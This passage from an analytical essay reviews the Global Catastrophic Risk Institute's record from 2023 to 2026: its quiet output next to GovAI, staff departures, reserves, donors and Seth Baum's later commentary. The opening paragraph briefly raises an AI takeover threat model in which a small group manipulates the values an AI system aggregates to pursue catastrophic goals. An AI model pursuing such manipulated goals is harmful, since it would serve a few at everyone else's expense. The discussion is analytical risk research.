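The paper also fills a gap in Baum's work on takeover. Baum says there that people are unlikely to design an AI system with catastrophic goals, because people generally don't want catastrophes. Most people don't, but a small group could want an outcome that is catastrophic for everyone else, and could try to get it by manipulating the values that a system aggregates.

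### A missed opening or a division of labor?

GCRI had a quiet 2023, while GovAI had its most productive year so far. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) calls 2023 "the most consequential year for AI governance yet". GovAI also said it was better placed than any other nonprofit to respond, because its team had seen the importance of AI nearly a decade earlier. GCRI had studied AI for even longer and could have made a similar claim.

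Both are self-assessments, and an annual report is written partly for donors. GovAI had good reason to sound confident, and GCRI was unusually frank in calling its year quiet. GovAI also had a larger staff working on a single subject. GCRI had two people, one of them busy at Berkeley, and could not have matched GovAI's output.

GCRI arguably didn't need to publish another general paper on AI governance. Attention and talent were pouring into the field, so one more would probably have added little. Far fewer people were asking health agencies to prepare for nuclear winter. GCRI also helped AI governance in ways that suited its size, by advising newcomers and supporting Barrett's work.

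In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Journalists and politicians then had to judge whether that comparison was reasonable. GCRI was one of the few organizations that had studied all three risks, and it had just announced that it wanted to help the public make sense of major events. Even a short article on how the three compare, and what is uncertain about each, would have been useful and would not have required new research.

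The division of labor therefore explains GCRI's research better than its public silence. In the 2024 Annual Report, Baum took full responsibility for how small GCRI's team had become. He wrote that GCRI faced a "siloed environment" with more interest in work on single risks than in its cross-risk agenda, but that "there was still a lot that we could have done differently". He did not specifically mention AI or 2023. Still, the May 2023 statement was a rare case of people outside the field comparing the risks themselves.

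## Staff, money and the plans for 2024

Keeping up public commentary for a whole year depended on how many people GCRI had and how long it could pay them. This is harder than writing a short article comparing AI with nuclear war and pandemics, which would have taken GCRI a few days.

If each commentary takes three days to research, write and place, publishing one a month would take 36 days a year, or about a sixth of one person's working time. Two people could manage that alongside their research, but they couldn't also respond to every big story as it broke.

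An organization needs money it can spend on the specific work it plans, since a donor who pays for AI research may not want to fund articles about Ukraine. How easily it could replace a person or a donor also matters. A large university department can usually cover for a lecturer who leaves, but an institute with two staff may lose half its expertise if one leaves.

### From five people to one

GCRI once hoped to become much larger. In 2018, it announced a $250,000 donation from Gordon Irlam and called it a first step toward raising $1.5 million to start scaling up. The money would mainly pay Baum and a colleague, Robert de Neufville, during 2019. GCRI then wanted to bring Barrett on full-time and possibly make another senior hire.

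GCRI grew a little as Owe, who had first come as an intern in 2018, joined the staff in 2021 and the team reached its peak of five. By the end of 2022 its ambition to grow had faded. It was asking for money to extend its current operations rather than to expand the team, though it said it would welcome the chance to expand.

GCRI lost more than research time when Owe and Fitzgerald left that winter. Owe had contributed to six publications and knew the ethics of AI, space and the environment. Fitzgerald had mentored women, non-binary and transgender people interested in catastrophic risk, and had begun working with an organization for women of color in peace and security. Baum and Barrett had to take over any of this work they wanted to continue.

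Barrett left the core team in late 2024 to become a senior technical advisor at the National Risk Management Center, part of the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency. GCRI said the new job prevented him from continuing as director of research, so he became a senior advisor to the institute instead. Baum lists four earlier grants from the department, totaling $185,000 between 2013 and 2016, for research that he and Barrett, GCRI's founders, did on emerging technologies and cybersecurity.

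Moving an expert on catastrophic risk into government may well have helped GCRI's cause, but it left Baum as the only member of the core team.

### How long the money would last

At the end of 2022, GCRI had an annual budget of about $350,000 and enough reserves to operate through early 2024. It did not publish the total reserves, but if "early 2024" meant the end of February, they had to cover 14 months at roughly $29,000 a month, or an estimated $410,000.

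GCRI doesn't publish salaries either, so outsiders can't tell how much it saved when Owe and Fitzgerald left. The table shows how long $410,000 would last from January 2023 at three levels of spending, with no new donations.

| Spending per year | Reserves would last | Until about |
|---|---|---|
| $350,000 (no savings) | 14 months | End of February 2024 |
| $250,000 | 20 months | August 2024 |
| $175,000 (half) | 28 months | April 2025 |

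The bottom row is possible, since the team fell from four people to two and GCRI may not have been paying Barrett a full salary, as he also had roles at Berkeley. But GCRI already knew that Owe was leaving when it gave its figures. If those figures allowed for this, its reserves were smaller than $410,000 and the table counts some of the savings twice. A cautious estimate is that the departures gave GCRI several more months.

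No public figures can be found for GCRI's budget, reserves or fundraising target at the end of 2023. Live Forever Club's summary of the 2023 report includes none, and the 2024 Annual Report has no financial section.

### Two main donors

Most of the large grants that Baum lists for GCRI since 2018 came from Irlam's charitable foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund gave GCRI money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and once also from the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb.

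| Year on Baum's list | Irlam | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $310,000 | none listed |
| 2019 | $250,000 | none listed |
| 2020 | none listed | $140,000 |
| 2021 | $200,000 | $257,000 |
| 2022 | $200,000 | none listed |
| 2023 | none listed | none listed |
| 2024 | none listed | $53,000 |

Baum notes that the list covers only "select major items", and it clearly omits some money. According to the EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given GCRI nearly $450,000 by June 2022, about $50,000 more than the grants Baum lists up to then. Irlam also paid for the 2023 advising program, so GCRI did have some support that year.

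Even so, the listed grants fell sharply between 2021 and 2024. Those for 2021 add up to $457,000, well over a year's budget, which probably helps to explain how GCRI built up its reserves. The one grant listed for 2024 would have paid for about eight weeks of spending at the 2022 rate.

Irlam's larger gifts were for work on AI. GCRI therefore relied heavily on a donor who was funding work on one risk, although its main selling point was that it studied all of them. The terms seem to have been fairly broad, since GCRI planned to use part of the 2022 gift to help people enter the wider field of catastrophic risk as well as AI.

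One reason Irlam gave for the 2018 gift was that GCRI was among the few US organizations working on these issues. That was a good argument at the time, but it weakened as the field grew. By 2023, a donor worried about AI could choose among many organizations, several with far more staff than GCRI.

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 made fundraising harder across the field. Baum's list of funders does not include FTX, so GCRI probably felt the effects indirectly, as groups that had counted on FTX money turned to the remaining donors. GCRI responded with a public statement urging organizations to consider the merits of a funder before taking its money. The advice is sensible but hard for a very small institute to follow, because refusing one of two main donors could force it to close.

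Competition for funding was still strong in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* lists what various groups would receive if other donors supplied another $5 million or $10 million. Several would receive something only from the larger sum, so an applicant could persuade the fund that its work was worth supporting and still not get the money.

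### What became of the plans for 2024

According to Live Forever Club, GCRI's priorities for 2024 were public outreach and support for a more global field of catastrophic risk. Public outreach was essentially the plan for 2023 too, but GCRI now had half the staff it had when it first proposed that plan.

GCRI again fell short on outreach. The 2024 Annual Report has sections on research and community support but none on outreach, which had its own section two years earlier.

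One of the year's research projects, a survey on the origin of COVID-19, served some of the purposes of outreach. According to GCRI's *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the public had until then heard only from the experts and commentators who chose to speak up, and they might not have been typical. A survey can give journalists and officials a better idea of what experts as a whole think. GCRI led the project jointly with Nemesys Insights. Such partnerships can let a tiny institute take on work that would be too much for its own staff.

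GCRI did better at supporting a global field, though on a small scale. One of its three Fellows for 2024 was working on catastrophic risk in Africa and another on international peace and East Asia. The advising program again drew people from around the world, but far fewer than before, so GCRI gave less help overall.

Baum spent much of 2024 preparing GCRI to be more successful as an organization. He admitted that this included "a lot of things that I should have done a long time ago" and expected the results to show in 2025. GCRI had also described 2023 as a time to reconsider its direction, and in 2022 it had put significant effort into assessing whether to do more outreach. A team this small can easily spend too long deciding what to do. After three years of deliberation, GCRI would probably have learned more about its talent for outreach by publishing a dozen commentaries than by planning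 further.

### Baum's explanation

Some evidence supports Baum's complaint that the field is siloed. In 2024 Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders, gave $2.5 million in general support to GovAI, which works only on AI. The grant was about seven times GCRI's 2022 budget.

But Open Philanthropy also funded work that was not tied to one risk. It gave $189,000 to Carreras con Impacto for a mentorship program and online courses, and $62,000 for courses on existential risk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, both under a heading for building capacity across the global catastrophic risks. The mentoring resembles GCRI's advising program. Research on how the risks affect one another may have been harder to fund, but a preference among funders for work on single risks can't explain all of GCRI's difficulties.

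It doesn't readily explain the departures of 2022–23 either, since GCRI had enough money at the time to last more than a year. It also doesn't explain why GCRI wasn't trying to raise money for a larger team. Baum accepted full responsibility for GCRI's small size, and this seems more than a courtesy, although he didn't say which decisions he regretted.

After Barrett left, GCRI considered disbanding. Baum decided against it because he still saw a need for an independent institute with a cross-risk approach. He also thought that being small made GCRI more agile, though he admitted this imposed "profound limitations".

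This kind of research is needed, but not necessarily from GCRI. Baum could probably do much of the same work at a university, with colleagues nearby and someone else to handle the administration. But closing GCRI would have saved little money once it had only one member of staff, and would have ended or displaced an advising program that people already knew. An independent institute can also change subject quickly without permission from a department or a funder focused on one risk. On balance, keeping GCRI open for another year or two was reasonable, provided that Baum used that freedom.

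### GCRI in 2025 and 2026

GCRI moved to a new website, gcri.org, and Baum began to publish the kind of commentary he had proposed in 2022. He lists three articles on AI between April 2025 and July 2026, the last about recent cybersecurity incidents and the US government's response. Early in 2026 he also wrote about the danger of nuclear escalation in Ukraine and about what the Iran war meant for nuclear proliferation, AI and climate change. These articles connect current events to several risks, which GCRI had said it was unusually well placed to do.

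GCRI also drew on people outside its staff. In March 2026 it published a symposium of expert articles on whether and how to pursue world peace. Baum and four colleagues with backgrounds in military affairs and international security wrote a report, dated August 2026, on how armed forces affect catastrophic risk. Armed forces can start wars, for example, but they also develop new technologies and help manage disasters.

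Baum's largest project of the period is a series on democracy and catastrophic risk, with seven articles between April 2025 and July 2026. He began it out of concern about the 2024 US election and the Trump administration, but he traces many of the problems to the 1970s, when he says Americans became more individualistic and less involved in civic life. He argues that a weaker democracy makes all of the major risks harder to deal with.

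This work led him to criticize his own career. Experts like him usually give politically neutral advice directly to officials. Baum now thinks that this cuts ordinary citizens out of the process and leaves no organized public ready to push back when officials ignore good advice. He cites the Americans who campaigned for nuclear arms control in the 1980s as an example of what citizens can achieve. He accepts that campaigns can also do harm, and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example of people misjudging the risks.

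Baum's aims for the public had grown since 2022. By 2026 he wanted people to organize, press politicians for better policies and help elect better politicians, as well as understand the risks. GCRI can study and encourage this, but its role in elections is limited because it operates under an American charity, and US law bars such charities from campaigning for or against candidates. Organizing large numbers of people also takes far more staff than writing articles, so GCRI would have to rely on other groups for most of that work.

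Baum's account of this work mentions no new core staff. The advising program has continued, and Baum says in *Bio* that it has supported more than 300 people over seven years, which implies another round in 2025. He leads that program, runs the institute and writes much of its research, so most of GCRI's work could stop if he were ill for a long time or took another job.
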